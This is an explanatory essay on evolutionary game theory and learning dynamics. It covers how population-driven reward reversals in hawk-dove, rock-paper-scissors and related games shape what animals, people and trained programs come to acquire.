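# What Learners Acquire When the Population Reverses the Reward

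## What does it mean for the population to reverse a reward?

Evolutionary game theory studies contests in which the best way to behave depends on how everyone else behaves. Biologists developed it in the 1970s to explain animal fighting, and economists, philosophers and computer scientists have since applied it to other kinds of learners. In a common pattern, a behaviour benefits individuals while few of them use it, so more adopt it, until it is so widespread that it harms them more than it helps. The learners have then reversed the reward by adopting the behaviour, even though the rules of the contest are the same.

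An early example is the balance of sons and daughters. In 1930 the geneticist Ronald Fisher asked why so many species have about as many males as females, even where most males never mate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002), he answered by counting grandchildren. When males are scarce, the average male has more offspring than the average female, so parents who produce sons have more grandchildren. Sons then become more common until this advantage disappears. When females are scarce, parents who produce daughters have the advantage.

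A learner rewarded for boldness last month and for caution this month might end up bold, cautious, erratic, good at reading others, or much as it was before. We need a few terms to tell these outcomes apart.

A strategy is a rule for what to do in a contest. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, let the rule depend on earlier events in the fight, so "strike back if struck" counts as one strategy. The payoff is what the contest adds to a player's success, measured in offspring for an animal or points for a computer program. The population state is the share of each strategy in the population. For a single learner, it is the mix of actions in the learner's own policy (its rule for choosing actions) and in its opponents' policies. Negative frequency dependence means that a strategy's payoff falls as the strategy becomes more common.

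### Hawks and doves

In the hawk-dove game two animals want the same thing. A hawk attacks and keeps going until it wins or gets hurt. A dove retreats from an attack and shares with another dove. These are the payoffs to the animal named on the left:

| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 0 | 3 |
| Dove | 1 | 2 |

(Hilbe (2025), in *An introduction to evolutionary game theory*, uses the same game with every number one lower, which makes no difference to which strategy does better.)

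Let p be the share of hawks, and suppose animals meet at random. A hawk then earns 0 × p + 3 × (1 − p) = 3 − 3p on average, and a dove earns 1 × p + 2 × (1 − p) = 2 − p. The hawk's advantage is therefore 1 − 2p, which is positive when hawks make up less than half the population and negative when they make up more. With 10% hawks, a hawk earns 2.7 and a dove 1.9, while with 90% hawks, a hawk earns 0.3 and a dove 1.1.

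The four payoffs in the table stayed the same, and only the opponents changed. The reversal is also relative, because a hawk among hawks still earns a little, just less than a dove would. As doves become more common, a dove's raw payoff rises, because it earns more against another dove than against a hawk. But its lead over the hawk falls, and that lead decides which strategy spreads. The spread of hawks makes the population poorer, since everyone earns 2 when all are doves and 1.5 when half are hawks.

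Maynard Smith and Price found the same reversal in simulated fights with more moves. They ran 2,000 contests for each pairing of five strategies, including Hawk and Mouse. Mouse fled at the first dangerous attack. Against a Mouse opponent, Hawk averaged 80.0 points and Mouse 29.0, but against a Hawk opponent, Hawk averaged −19.5 and Mouse 19.5.

At p = ½ hawks and doves earn the same, so there is no longer a reason to switch. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, gave the general idea: a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best reply to the others. Nobody gains by changing alone. He proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has such an equilibrium, provided players may use mixed strategies, which means choosing at random with fixed probabilities. In this game, "play hawk half the time" is an equilibrium strategy. (There are two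 more equilibria, with one player always hawk and the other always dove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves these out, which is right only if both players have to play alike.)

An evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, has to meet a stricter standard: once nearly everyone uses it, no rare alternative can spread. Any newcomer must either earn less against the common strategy than the common strategy earns against itself, or tie there and then do worse against its own kind than the common strategy does against it. The half-and-half mixture passes by the second route. Against it, everything earns 1.5. Now take a newcomer that plays hawk with probability m. The mixture earns 2.5 − 2m against this newcomer, and the newcomer earns 2 − 2m² against itself. The difference is 2(m − ½)², which is positive unless the newcomer is also half-and-half. (A population can hold the same balance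 with half its members always hawks and half always doves.)

Self-play, a common way to train game-playing programs, is the extreme case. The program practises against copies of itself, so p is its own probability of playing hawk. Whenever training makes it more hawkish, its opponent becomes more hawkish too.

Many games never reverse the reward like this. In the stag hunt, hunting stag earns 10 if the partner joins in and nothing otherwise, while hunting hare earns 7 regardless. Stag is the better choice only when more than 70% of the others choose it. Above that share, learners who switch to stag raise its average reward further. In Hilbe's version of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns one point more than cooperating whatever the others do.

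### Rock, paper, scissors

In a non-transitive game, such as rock-paper-scissors, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so no strategy is best overall. If a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, rock's average payoff is the share of scissors in the population minus the share of paper, because rock beats scissors and loses to paper. Rock earns 0.3 on average when the population is 50% scissors and 20% paper, and −0.3 when those two shares are swapped.

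The formula does not include rock's own share, so rock lowers its own payoff only indirectly, whereas hawks lower theirs directly by meeting other hawks. When rock is common, paper does well and starts to spread, and the reward for rock turns negative only after paper has begun to rise.

Playing each move a third of the time is a Nash equilibrium here, but it is not an ESS. Rock earns 0 against that mixture, the mixture earns 0 against rock, and rock earns 0 against itself, so selection does not eliminate a rare rock-player.

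The number of strategies also affects how the population can move. With two strategies, the population state is a point on a line from all doves to all hawks. The share of hawks rises when it is below one half and falls when it is above. If it changes in small steps, it can only settle at one half, but if everybody switches at once, it can overshoot. With three strategies, the state is a point in a triangle, so it can circle the middle. Whether it keeps circling depends on the sizes of the wins and losses.

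Three strategies can also coexist in steady shares, though, rather than replace one another in a cycle. Hilbe gives a two-player game in which whoever does a job loses 3, and both players gain 5 if it is done early or 4 if it is done late. A player can volunteer early, wait and volunteer late if necessary, or never volunteer. Each strategy can spread when it is rare, and the shares settle at 1/4, 3/16 and 9/16, respectively.

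### Reversals from outside

Rewards also reverse for reasons unrelated to the population. A plant suited to wet soil does well in wet years and poorly in a drought, however many of its kind grow there. To a single plant or animal, the two kinds of reversal can look the same, because in both cases what worked last year fails this year.

We can tell the two kinds of reversal apart by holding the shares of the strategies constant. A seasonal reversal will still arrive on time, but one that the population causes will not arrive at all. The two also put different pressure on a learner. In hawk-dove, learners can reach a state, half hawks, at which the pressure is zero. No such state exists if hawk is the better strategy in summer and dove in winter regardless of p. Faster learning also makes a reversal that the population causes arrive sooner, but it doesn't change when a seasonal one arrives.

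How much this matters to one learner depends on how much of the population it makes up. A single lizard among hundreds barely changes the share of lizards using each strategy, so those shares are effectively outside its control. A program in self-play makes up the whole population, so when it changes its strategy, the shares change too.

### The side-blotched lizard

The best-known natural case is that of side-blotched lizards in California, whose males have orange, blue or yellow throats. Orange males are aggressive and hold large territories with many females. Blue males hold smaller territories and guard their mates. Yellow males hold no territory and sneak matings on other males' land. *The Evolutionary Stable Strategy (ESS)*, a set of UC Santa Cruz course notes, explains how each type beats one other. Orange males overpower blue ones. Yellow males get past orange ones by imitating females,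 including the head movements females use to reject a male. Blue males recognise the yellow males and chase them off.

Curtis Lively told The New York Times (2026) that he and Barry Sinervo were puzzling over their field data in a coffee shop when Sinervo jumped up and shouted "It's rock-paper-scissors!" They published the result as *The rock–paper–scissors game and the evolution of alternative male strategies* (1996). Blue was common in 1991, orange in 1992, yellow in 1993 and 1994, and blue again in 1995.

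One full rotation at one sandstone outcrop is weak evidence for a cycle. The effects of neighbours, reported in the pages of the paper that Hilbe reproduces, are more convincing. For each orange neighbour in 1992, a blue male lost sole access to 0.11 females on average, while a yellow male gained sole access to 0.23. For each yellow neighbour, a blue male gained access to 0.25 females, shared with other males. So each type's payoff depended on its neighbours, in the directions the game requires. Weather may still play a part, as *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game* (Corl, Guzman and colleagues, 2026) lists climate among the other possible causes of the cycles.

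Corl and colleagues also found only two versions of the colour gene, although biologists had long modelled one for each of the three colours. All 44 orange males in the sample carried two copies of one version, and 42 of the 45 blue males carried at least one copy of the other. Yellow males had no version of their own, and the great majority were genetically like blue males. Corl and colleagues propose that a male with the blue version becomes a yellow sneaker if he fails to get a territory. Some yellow males later turn blue permanently, typically when a territory opens up.

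This flexibility seems to help the game persist. In simulated populations of 100 lizards, the model with three genetic types lost one of its gene versions in 91% of runs. A model with two versions, in which 40% of the males with the blue version became yellow, lost one in 3% of runs.

### What a learner might acquire, and how to find out

An individual's behaviour in one population state is a poor guide to what that individual is like. A yellow male who looks like a born sneaker after a few weeks of observation may turn out to be a blue male who had no territory, once the one next door becomes vacant. The same is true of people and trained programs.

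Here, "disposition" means a tendency of an individual learner that persists when the population state changes. Testing for a disposition involves freezing the learner, so that it can act but no longer learn, and placing it in other population states. In the hawk-dove game, the test needs at least one population with few hawks and one with many, because a learner that always plays hawk and one that plays whichever strategy earns more reward will both play hawk among doves.

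| What the learner might have acquired | What it does after the move |
|---|---|
| A fixed habit | Plays hawk among 10% hawks and among 90% hawks |
| A mixed strategy | Plays hawk about half the time in both |
| A response to opponents | Plays hawk against doves and dove against hawks |
| A biased valuation | Overrates hawk, and so keeps choosing it when hawks are somewhat past one half |
| A changed way of changing | May show nothing until it can learn again, then adapts faster or slower than a newcomer |
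| General skill | Does better than a newcomer against many kinds of opponent, including unfamiliar ones |

These can overlap. A wrestler may have good balance, which helps against everybody, and also a favourite throw that he attempts too often.

Maynard Smith and Price's simulation shows why the move is necessary. One of their strategies, Retaliator, fights gently unless its opponent attacks dangerously, and then usually hits back. In a population of Mice and Retaliators nobody ever starts a dangerous fight, so the two behave identically and both average 29.0 points. Watching them there couldn't distinguish a timid animal from a conditionally peaceful one. Among Hawks, Mouse runs away and averages 19.5, while Retaliator fights and averages −22.3.

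The test requires a decision about what to freeze. A yellow lizard's genes stay constant in nature, but his colour can still change when he finds a territory. If the test freezes only his genes, the rule "hold a territory if you can, sneak if you can't" persists, and sneaking is only what that rule produces in a crowded year. For a neural network, experimenters usually fix the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and let the network react to what it sees. A frozen network may therefore still adjust to an opponent during a game, which counts as a response it has already acquired. To detect a change in how the network learns, the experimenter has to let learning resume after the move and compare its speed with that of a learner without the same history.

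## Does learning settle when the reward keeps reversing?

Learning settles in hawk-dove but usually not in rock-paper-scissors. This affects the freezing test, because how a learner looks depends on when the experimenter freezes it, unless it has settled.

Most of the theory uses the replicator equation, in which a strategy's share grows or shrinks in proportion to how far its payoff lies above or below the average:

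rate of change of x = x × (payoff of the strategy − average payoff)

Here x is the strategy's share of the population. The equation originally described animals that inherit their behaviour, but Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003) explain in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* that it also covers copying. If players occasionally compare themselves with someone picked at random, and switch to that person's strategy with a probability proportional to how much more it earns, the shares follow the same equation. For a program in self-play, x can stand for the probability of a move. The equation doesn't include mutation, so a strategy that nobody uses stays unused.

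In the hawk-dove game, where p is the share of hawks, the equation becomes:

rate of change of p = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)

When 10% of the population are hawks, their share rises at 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.072 per unit of time. Near one half, the remaining gap halves about every 1.4 units of time, so the population settles there without the reward reversing on the way.

### Why rock-paper-scissors goes round

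In standard rock-paper-scissors, let r, p and s now be the shares of rock, paper and scissors. Rock's payoff is s − p, paper's is r − s, and scissors' is p − r. The average payoff is always zero, since each win is somebody else's loss, so each share's percentage growth rate equals its payoff. These three rates add up to zero. The percentage growth rate of a product is the sum of its factors' rates, so r × p × s never changes.

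The product of the three shares is 1/27, or about 0.037, when the shares are equal, and smaller otherwise. A population that starts with 50% rock, 30% paper and 20% scissors has a product of 0.030. It stays on the closed loop of states with that product, so over repeated cycles it neither settles at the equal mixture nor drifts further from it.

Its time average is still the equal mixture. Rock's share ends a full lap where it began, so its growth rate, s − p, must average zero over the lap. Scissors and paper therefore have the same average share. The same argument for paper shows that rock and scissors have the same average share, so each of the three averages one third.

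The last iterate, meaning the strategy held when training stops, can be anywhere on the loop. If training stops at the starting point, the learner plays rock half the time, and an opponent who always plays paper wins an average of 0.3 points per game. No opponent can beat the equal mixture on average, but the learner never plays it. To get it, someone would have to record the strategies during training, average them and give the result to the learner.

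The learner also accumulates nothing from lap to lap. The three shares fully describe a learner in this model, so after a full lap it is exactly as it was before. The size of the loop persists, but the starting point determined it before any learning took place.

All this depends on a win being worth exactly what a loss costs. If a win is worth b and a loss costs a, the product grows, in percentage terms, at the rate

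(b − a) × ½[(r − p)² + (p − s)² + (s − r)²]

The squares are all zero only when the shares are equal. So if a win is larger than a loss, the product keeps rising and the population spirals in to the equal mixture, which in this version is also an ESS. If a win is smaller than a loss, the population spirals out. Hofbauer and Sigmund give the condition for games where the three wins and three losses differ in size. The population spirals in if the three wins multiplied together exceed the three losses multiplied together.

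In the example of the outward spiral, a win adds 0.55 to a player's payoff and a loss subtracts 1. The population comes close to all rock, then all paper, then all scissors, and each phase lasts about 1.8 times as long as the one before. While nearly everybody plays rock, the few scissors-players lose almost every game, and their share shrinks at a rate of 1. Once paper takes over, scissors grows back at a rate of only 0.55, so it needs 1/0.55 (about 1.8) times as long to recover as it took to shrink.

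Even the time average does not settle here. By the end of a long rock phase, rock accounts for about 54% of the time so far, scissors 30% and paper 16%. By the end of the next phase, paper has the 54% share. The average moves around a triangle, the same one that players would follow if they kept switching to the best reply to the current population. Hofbauer, Sorin and Viossat explain this match in *Time Average Replicator and Best Reply Dynamics*, showing that the time average of the replicator equation always eventually behaves approximately like best-reply play.

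### Learning in rounds

In the replicator equation, each strategy's share of the population changes smoothly, but animals breed in generations and programs update in steps. In standard rock-paper-scissors, these steps alone push the population away from an equal mix of the three strategies.

Suppose that in each round every share is multiplied by one plus its payoff. Starting from 50% rock, 30% paper and 20% scissors, the payoffs are −0.1 for rock, 0.3 for paper and −0.2 for scissors. The new shares are 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, 0.3 × 1.3 = 0.39 and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Repeating this gives:

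| Rounds completed | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Payoff to scissors in the next round | Product of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | −0.20 | 0.030 |
| 1 | 0.450 | 0.390 | 0.160 | −0.06 | 0.028 |
| 2 | 0.347 | 0.503 | 0.150 | +0.16 | 0.026 |
| 3 | 0.224 | 0.602 | 0.174 | +0.38 | 0.023 |
| 4 | 0.128 | 0.632 | 0.240 | +0.50 | 0.019 |
| 10 | 0.327 | 0.008 | 0.664 | −0.32 | 0.002 |

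The game penalises scissors in the first two rounds and rewards it in the third, because by then paper has become more common than rock. A learner that learned to avoid scissors in the first two rounds would therefore make the wrong choice in the third.

The product falls in every round unless the three shares are equal. Call the three payoffs u, v and w. Each round multiplies the product by (1 + u)(1 + v)(1 + w). The payoffs sum to zero, so these three factors average 1. The geometric mean of positive numbers is never larger than their arithmetic mean, so the factors multiply to at most 1. They multiply to exactly 1 only if they are all equal, which means that all three payoffs are zero and the shares are equal. From any other mixture of the three moves, the population moves outward.

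Smaller steps slow this down. If shares respond to only a tenth of the payoff, ten rounds cover about as much ground as one round did before, but they lower the product by about 0.7% instead of 6.4%. Steps that shrink quickly enough can halt the drift before the population reaches the edge, though they don't bring it back. Multiplying each share by e raised to its payoff and then rescaling, a common rule in machine learning, also drifts outward. And if a win is worth only slightly more than a loss costs, large steps can outweigh the inward pull. (Some training methods damp the circling, which can also occur in neural networks.)

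### Learners that keep coming back

Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) showed in *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* that the circling occurs much more generally, not just under the replicator equation or when a population plays against itself. They studied separate learners in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss.

Their learners use a family of algorithms called "follow the regularized leader". Each learner keeps a running total of what each action would have earned so far. It then plays the mixture of actions with the highest total after subtracting a penalty, which stops it from putting everything on the action currently ahead. One choice of penalty produces the replicator equation, and another produces a form of gradient ascent, in which the learner moves its strategy in the direction that most increases its payoff.

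These algorithms do very well by the common standard of regret, which is how much more a learner would have earned per unit of time with the best single strategy in hindsight. In continuous time, regret shrinks at least as fast as 1/t, whatever the opponents do. Yet if the game has an equilibrium in which every action has some probability, almost every pair of learners returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, a property called Poincaré recurrence.

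The proof combines two facts. First, when a set of slightly different starting points is plotted by the gaps between each learner's running totals, the set stretches and bends as the learners adapt but keeps its volume, so it can't shrink to a point. Second, a quantity that stays constant along each path keeps the strategies away from the edge. For two replicator learners playing rock-paper-scissors, this quantity is the product of all six probabilities. A set that keeps its volume and stays in a bounded region eventually has to pass through places where it has already been.

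Low regret is therefore poor evidence that a learner has settled. A designer who sees only near-zero regret can't tell whether the learner has reached the equilibrium or is still cycling around it.

These learners do acquire something permanent if some actions are not part of any equilibrium. If rock-paper-scissors has a fourth move that loses to the other three, the learners gradually abandon it and keep circling among rock, paper and scissors. Avoiding the fourth move is a disposition, since a frozen learner will avoid it in any population. According to Mertikopoulos and colleagues, these learners can converge completely only if the game has a single equilibrium and that equilibrium involves no randomising.

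### Cycles that attract

Under recurrence, different starting points lead to different cycles. In some other games, learners from many starting points end up on the same cycle and return to it after a small disturbance.

The classic example comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who studied fictitious play in 1964. In fictitious play, each player chooses the best reply to the average of the opponent's past moves. These averages converge to equilibrium in zero-sum games, but Shapley found a game in which they don't. It amounts to rock-paper-scissors in which a win scores 1, a loss scores 0 and a tie scores −1 for both players. If the first player has rock and the second has paper, the first does better by switching to scissors. Then the second does better with rock, the first with paper, the second with scissors and the first with rock again. When the second returns to paper, they have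 completed a six-step cycle without a tie.

Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, worked out which cycles of this kind are stable. They draw a graph with a point for every combination of moves and an arrow wherever one player would do better by switching. If the arrows form a loop with no way out, that loop is stable, and under the replicator equation it attracts all nearby states. This holds for any payoffs that keep the arrows pointing the same way. In Shapley's game no arrow leads from the six-step loop to a tie, so the loop is stable.

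A loop with exits can also be stable, and Biggar and Papadimitriou give a test for this based on the eigenvalues of a matrix. The test runs in polynomial time on any proposed cycle, although finding the cycle may take much longer. They also proved that a cycle is stable under best-reply play exactly when it is stable under the replicator equation. This is surprising because best-reply players switch abruptly while replicator learners change smoothly, and it suggests that the stable cycles depend more on the game than on the details of the learning rule.

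Replicator learners near such a cycle spend most of their time playing one move almost exclusively. If an experimenter freezes one while it is playing rock, it will seem to have a fixed habit of playing rock against everybody, but the same learner frozen a little later would play paper just as consistently. Only the order of the moves persists, and that order is a property of the pair, because each learner switches in response to the other.

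Averaging helps only with the shortest cycles. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Fictitious play cycles through the four combinations, but its average converges to the equilibrium. Earlier work had shown that the average doesn't converge for longer cycles in two-player games whose equilibrium uses every action, and Biggar and Papadimitriou extend this to more players. They also point to a family of three-player games with a six-step cycle on which the players can earn far more than at the equilibrium, so failing to converge isn't always bad for the learners.

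### When the game changes as well

Seasonal reversals can occur alongside reversals that the population causes. *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (Fiez, Sim and colleagues, 2021) studies games whose payoffs rise and fall on a fixed schedule while the equilibrium does not move. The learners still return repeatedly to near their starting points, but the time average of their strategies can differ from the equilibrium.

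Suppose the stakes in matching pennies rise and fall once per lap. High stakes make the learners adapt faster, so on every lap they move quickly through one part of the loop and slowly through another. Their average play then tilts towards the slow part. This tilt comes from the timing of the stakes, though a researcher might mistake it for a learned preference for heads. In two-player games, the average payoffs still converge to what the players would have earned at equilibrium.

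*Synchronization in Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games Triggers Divergence from Nash equilibrium* (Fujimoto, Ariu and Abe, 2025) lets the equilibrium move too. In its main example, two gradient learners play matching pennies with payoffs of 1 and −1, some of which vary by up to 0.1. The equilibrium probability of heads moves only between 0.475 and 0.525.

When the game doesn't oscillate, the learners take about 3.1 units of time per lap. If it oscillates ten times more slowly than that, or one and a half times faster, their paths get complicated but stay bounded, and the average converges to one half. If it oscillates at exactly the learners' own speed, each oscillation pushes them a little further from one half, like someone pushing a swing in time, and the average doesn't converge. By the paper's formula, the distance grows by about 0.11 per lap, so learners that start at one half would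 reach all heads or all tails within about five laps.

In a broader class of games with two actions per player, the learners' circling speed also varies. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that in these games the average generally diverges when the learners complete a whole number of laps per oscillation, and converges otherwise. Their proofs ignore the requirement that probabilities stay between 0 and 1, but their simulations showed the same effect with that requirement in place, and also with more actions. So the speed of learning can greatly change how a seasonal reversal affects the learner, even though it doesn't change when the reversal arrives.

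### Unequal time at each stage

Circling can still have a lasting effect if the population spends much longer at one stage than at the others. *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2005) reports an example in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the same two players meet for several rounds. The paper compares three strategies: always defect, always cooperate, and tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move.

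In a finite population with occasional mutations, the most common strategy shifts from always defect to tit-for-tat, then to always cooperate, and then back to always defect. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* explains these steps for a similar model in which players sometimes make mistakes. In a population of 100 defectors, a single tit-for-tat mutant has a 1.3% chance of taking over, compared with 1% for a mutant with no advantage. Tit-for-tat does as well against defectors as they do against each other, and better against other tit-for-tat players. Once everybody plays tit-for-tat, a single mistake can set off a long series of retaliations. Unconditional cooperators avoid these, so they spread, and defectors can then exploit them.

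Each stage lasts until a mutant takes over the population. If the waits were 100, 9,800 and 100 generations, the population would spend 98% of its time at the middle stage. Imhof and colleagues found that the time average can lie entirely on tit-for-tat, even though always defect is the only one of the three strategies that is a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that a player does worse by being the only one to switch away from it.

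An individual picked at a random moment would then almost certainly respond to its opponent, cooperating with cooperators and defecting against defectors. That is a much more definite result about dispositions than the equal mixture in rock-paper-scissors. But it still describes the population over time, and anyone who looked during one of the short defecting stages would find defectors.

Cycles of this kind can also occur in large populations. Toupo, Rand and Strogatz (2015) added mutation to the replicator equation for the same three strategies, along with a cost for tit-for-tat's greater complexity. For some mutation rates and costs, the population settled into a repeating cycle. Without mutation, the replicator equation for three strategies has no isolated cycles that could attract a population.

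Cycling also continues when more strategies are available. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes simulations in which populations keep moving between equilibria with different levels of cooperation. Usually a mutant that does as well as the established strategy spreads by chance, which allows a third strategy to invade that couldn't have done so directly. When nobody makes mistakes, unconditional cooperators can be that mutant in a population of tit-for-tat players. Such indirect invasions made up more than 80% of the transitions in populations above 500. Tit-for-tat's large share of the time may therefore depend on which rival strategies the modeller includes.

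### Losing a strategy for good

A population can also stop circling because one of its strategies dies out. In the worked example, paper is down to 0.8% after ten rounds. That is less than one individual in a population of 100, so paper would probably be gone. Without paper, rock beats scissors whatever their shares, and the population ends up all rock. Most of the simulated lizard populations with three genetic types also lost a type.

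Biologists at Stanford and Yale tested this in 2002 with three strains of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. One strain produces a toxin, one is sensitive to it, and one is resistant. The producer kills the sensitive strain. The sensitive strain outgrows the resistant one, because resistance interferes with taking up nutrients. The resistant strain outgrows the producer, because carrying the toxin genes slows the producer's growth. In liquid, the resistant strain grew at 0.59 times the rate of the sensitive one and 1.91 times the rate of the producer.

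The biologists grew the three strains together for a week, or about 66 generations, and moved a sample to fresh food every day. On plates where the sample kept its spatial pattern, all three survived. Patches of producers advanced into patches of sensitive bacteria, and resistant patches advanced into the producers. In shaken flasks, the sensitive strain and the producer fell below detectable levels, and only the resistant strain remained. The same happened on plates where the biologists scrambled the pattern at each transfer, so the difference wasn't due to growing in liquid.

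*Spatial structure*, a review of research on microbial communities, gives part of the reason. In a well-mixed population, a rare producer uses its own resources to make a toxin, but all its competitors share the space the toxin clears. On a surface, the producer's own offspring get most of that space.

After the flask experiment, nearly every cell is resistant and stays resistant wherever the experimenter puts it. By the standard of the freezing test, that is a fixed habit, but no cell learned it. The resistant cells had it from the start, and the others disappeared. The habit also lasts only as long as mutation doesn't bring the lost types back. The biologists stopped after a week because sensitive cells had begun to produce new resistant mutants, which would have changed the game.

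The survivor needn't be the strongest strain, either. In *Survival of the weakest in non-transitive asymmetric interactions*, the experimenters engineered three strains of *E. coli* so that each made a different toxin and killed one of the other two. The strain with the weakest attack came to dominate. In rock-paper-scissors terms, if rock is slow to eliminate scissors, scissors can survive long enough to eliminate paper, the only threat to rock.

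## Do learners become specialists, and do they come to overvalue what they do?

An even balance of hawk and dove can come from individuals that each play a mixed strategy, or from equal numbers of lifelong hawks and lifelong doves. Biologists call the second arrangement a polymorphism.

The two cases are identical in the replicator equation, which tracks only the share p, and p is one half in both. Payoffs in a large population don't differ either, since every strategy earns the same at that point. Orzack and Hines (2005), in *The Evolution of Strategy Variation*, call such a prediction "degenerate". Fisher's argument about sons and daughters leaves the same question open, because births would balance whether every parent had some of each or some parents had only sons and others only daughters.

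In a small group, hawk and dove no longer earn the same payoff, because no animal meets itself. Suppose there are five hawks and five doves. Each hawk can meet four other hawks and five doves, so it earns 3 × 5/9 = 1.67 on average. Each dove can meet five hawks and four other doves, so it earns (5 × 1 + 4 × 2)/9 = 1.44. A dove that switched to hawk would earn only 1.33, and a hawk that switched to dove would earn 1.56, so all ten do best by not switching, even though the hawks are better off. If all ten played hawk half the time and dove half the time, each would average 1.5.

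Specialists won't necessarily win. Orzack and Hines found that a finite population has effects both for and against a single mixing type, and that these effects are similar in size. In their simulations, that type evolved much less often than earlier work had reported, and how often depended on the population size, the kind of competition and the strategies present at the start. In *Pure versus mixed strategists*, Bergstrom and Godfrey-Smith (1998) found only subtle differences in how selection acts on a mix of specialists and on a single mixing type.

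Researchers therefore have to follow individuals, or at least measure how much the number of hawks varies from round to round. Ten mixers would produce three or fewer hawks, or seven or more, in about a third of rounds, while five fixed hawks and five fixed doves would produce five hawks every time. According to *Guides and cheats*, early foraging research concentrated on how often whole populations used a tactic and left it unclear whether individuals kept to one.

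### Great tits at the puzzle box

That research was about the producer-scrounger game, in which producers search for food and scroungers eat what producers find. Scroungers do well only when there are many producers to follow.

Aplin and Morand-Ferron (2017), in *Stable producer–scrounger dynamics in wild birds*, followed individual great tits in five subpopulations in Wytham Woods, near Oxford, over three winters. After training two males from each subpopulation to open a sliding door, they set out boxes with live mealworms behind it. Every bird wore a tag that the perch could read. A bird that opened the door counted as a producer on that visit. The door closed one second after the bird left, and any bird that got in during that second counted as a scrounger.

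In the first four weeks, a third of the rewarded visits were scrounges. The birds in every subpopulation fell into two groups, one scrounging on an average of 27% of its visits and the other on 86%. These preferences were strong, but only three of the 430 birds that made at least 50 visits over the three winters used a single tactic throughout.

Within a four-week period, stable differences between birds accounted for about half the variation in tactic. The figure was the same across years among 154 birds seen in more than one winter, although they had not encountered the box for 9 to 12 months in between. Producers were more consistent than scroungers, whose tactic was often temporary. All 88 birds classed as producers still produced in later years, while 54% of the 72 scroungers had become producers.

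Aplin and Morand-Ferron think skill explains this. Birds that arrived late or took longer to learn to open the door were more likely to scrounge. Boldness in exploring a strange room, a much-studied personality trait in this species, made no difference to scrounging among the 121 birds tested for it. A bird that opens the door gets better at it, which makes producing more worthwhile. Scrounging keeps a slow learner near the box until it masters the door.

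*Recent models for adaptive personality differences* (Dingemanse and Wolf, 2010) describes a model that supports this kind of explanation. In the model, selection leads every individual to the same mixed strategy if practice brings no benefit, but stable differences between individuals evolve if using a tactic makes it easier or more rewarding to use again. *Heterogeneous responsiveness to environmental stimuli* (Cavailles, Kuzmics and Grube, 2025) gives a similar two-part explanation for animals that differ in how readily they react to their surroundings. Negative frequency dependence explains why several types coexist, and small differences in the animals' condition explain why each animal keeps to its own type.

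The tits are good evidence that learners specialise, but weaker evidence that a learner's disposition survives a change in the population state. Aplin and Morand-Ferron didn't move birds between groups or change the share of scroungers, and the box supplied the same food in the same way throughout. They acknowledge that the birds might have been less consistent if someone had disturbed the task or the social network.

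### Identical learners that grow apart

Great tits differ in age, sex and skill before they ever see a puzzle box. Learners can also specialise when they start out identical.

In the previous section, a single number described every player, and hawk-dove settled at one half. Now suppose two players learn separately, one playing hawk with probability x and the other with probability y. Hawk's advantage is 1 − 2y for the first player and 1 − 2x for the second. If both are at 0.6, both do better by playing hawk less, and they return to one half together. But if the first is at 0.6 and the second at 0.4, hawk's advantage is +0.2 for the first and −0.2 for the second, so the first plays hawk even more and the second even less. Under the replicator equation, a small gap between them doubles about every 1.4 units of time, the same time it would take a small deviation they share to halve.

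People in a laboratory behaved much as this predicts. *Separating the Hawks from the Doves* reports an experiment in which players earned money continuously in a hawk-dove game for 120 seconds at a time. When they all belonged to one population, play came close to the mixed equilibrium. When the same people were split into two populations matched against each other, play moved clearly towards an equilibrium with fixed and very unequal roles.

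Duffy and Hopkins (2004), in *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games*, looked for the same thing in groups of six. In each of 100 rounds, every player either stayed out of a market, for $8, or entered it, for $8 + $2 × (2.1 − m), where m was the number of entrants. Two entrants earned $8.20 each, but three earned only $6.20. In one kind of equilibrium, two people always enter and four never do. In another, everyone enters 22% of the time and averages $8. A player's average payoff differs by at most 20 cents between these two equilibria, so it is hard to tell from payoffs which one a group has reached. It is easier to tell from the number of entrants, which never varies in the first and has a standard deviation of about one in the second.

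Duffy and Hopkins proved that two standard kinds of learner should eventually sort themselves into permanent entrants and permanent outsiders, or come very close to it. One kind repeats actions that have given it good payoffs, while the other also considers the payoff it would have received from the action it didn't take. The mixed equilibria are unstable for both kinds, for the same reason as in the two-player calculation.

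Nine groups of students played, and three of them could see each player's choices. Two of these three sorted themselves completely, one for the last 46 rounds and the other for the last 15, while the third did so for only seven rounds. Groups that learned only their own payoffs began to approach sorting near the end of the session, and telling players the payoff rule and the total number of entrants helped little. Neither learning model predicts that seeing individual choices matters. Perhaps a player who can see that the same two people always enter concludes sooner that the places are taken.

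Leimar, Dall and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioural specialization and learning in social networks*, asked how specialisation depends on the number of neighbours. They simulated groups of 99 identical individuals arranged in a ring, each playing the producer-scrounger game with a set number of neighbours. Most of their results use action-value learning, in which the learner keeps an estimate of the reward from each tactic and usually chooses the tactic with the higher estimate. After each round, it moves the estimate for the tactic it used towards the reward it received, by 10% of the difference for fast learners and 1% for slow ones.

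To measure how far apart the individuals had grown, Leimar and colleagues took the variance in their probabilities of producing and divided it by the largest variance possible for the same average. The result is 0 if everyone is alike and 1 if everyone uses one tactic exclusively. (If half the group produced 90% of the time and the other half 10%, it would be 0.64.)

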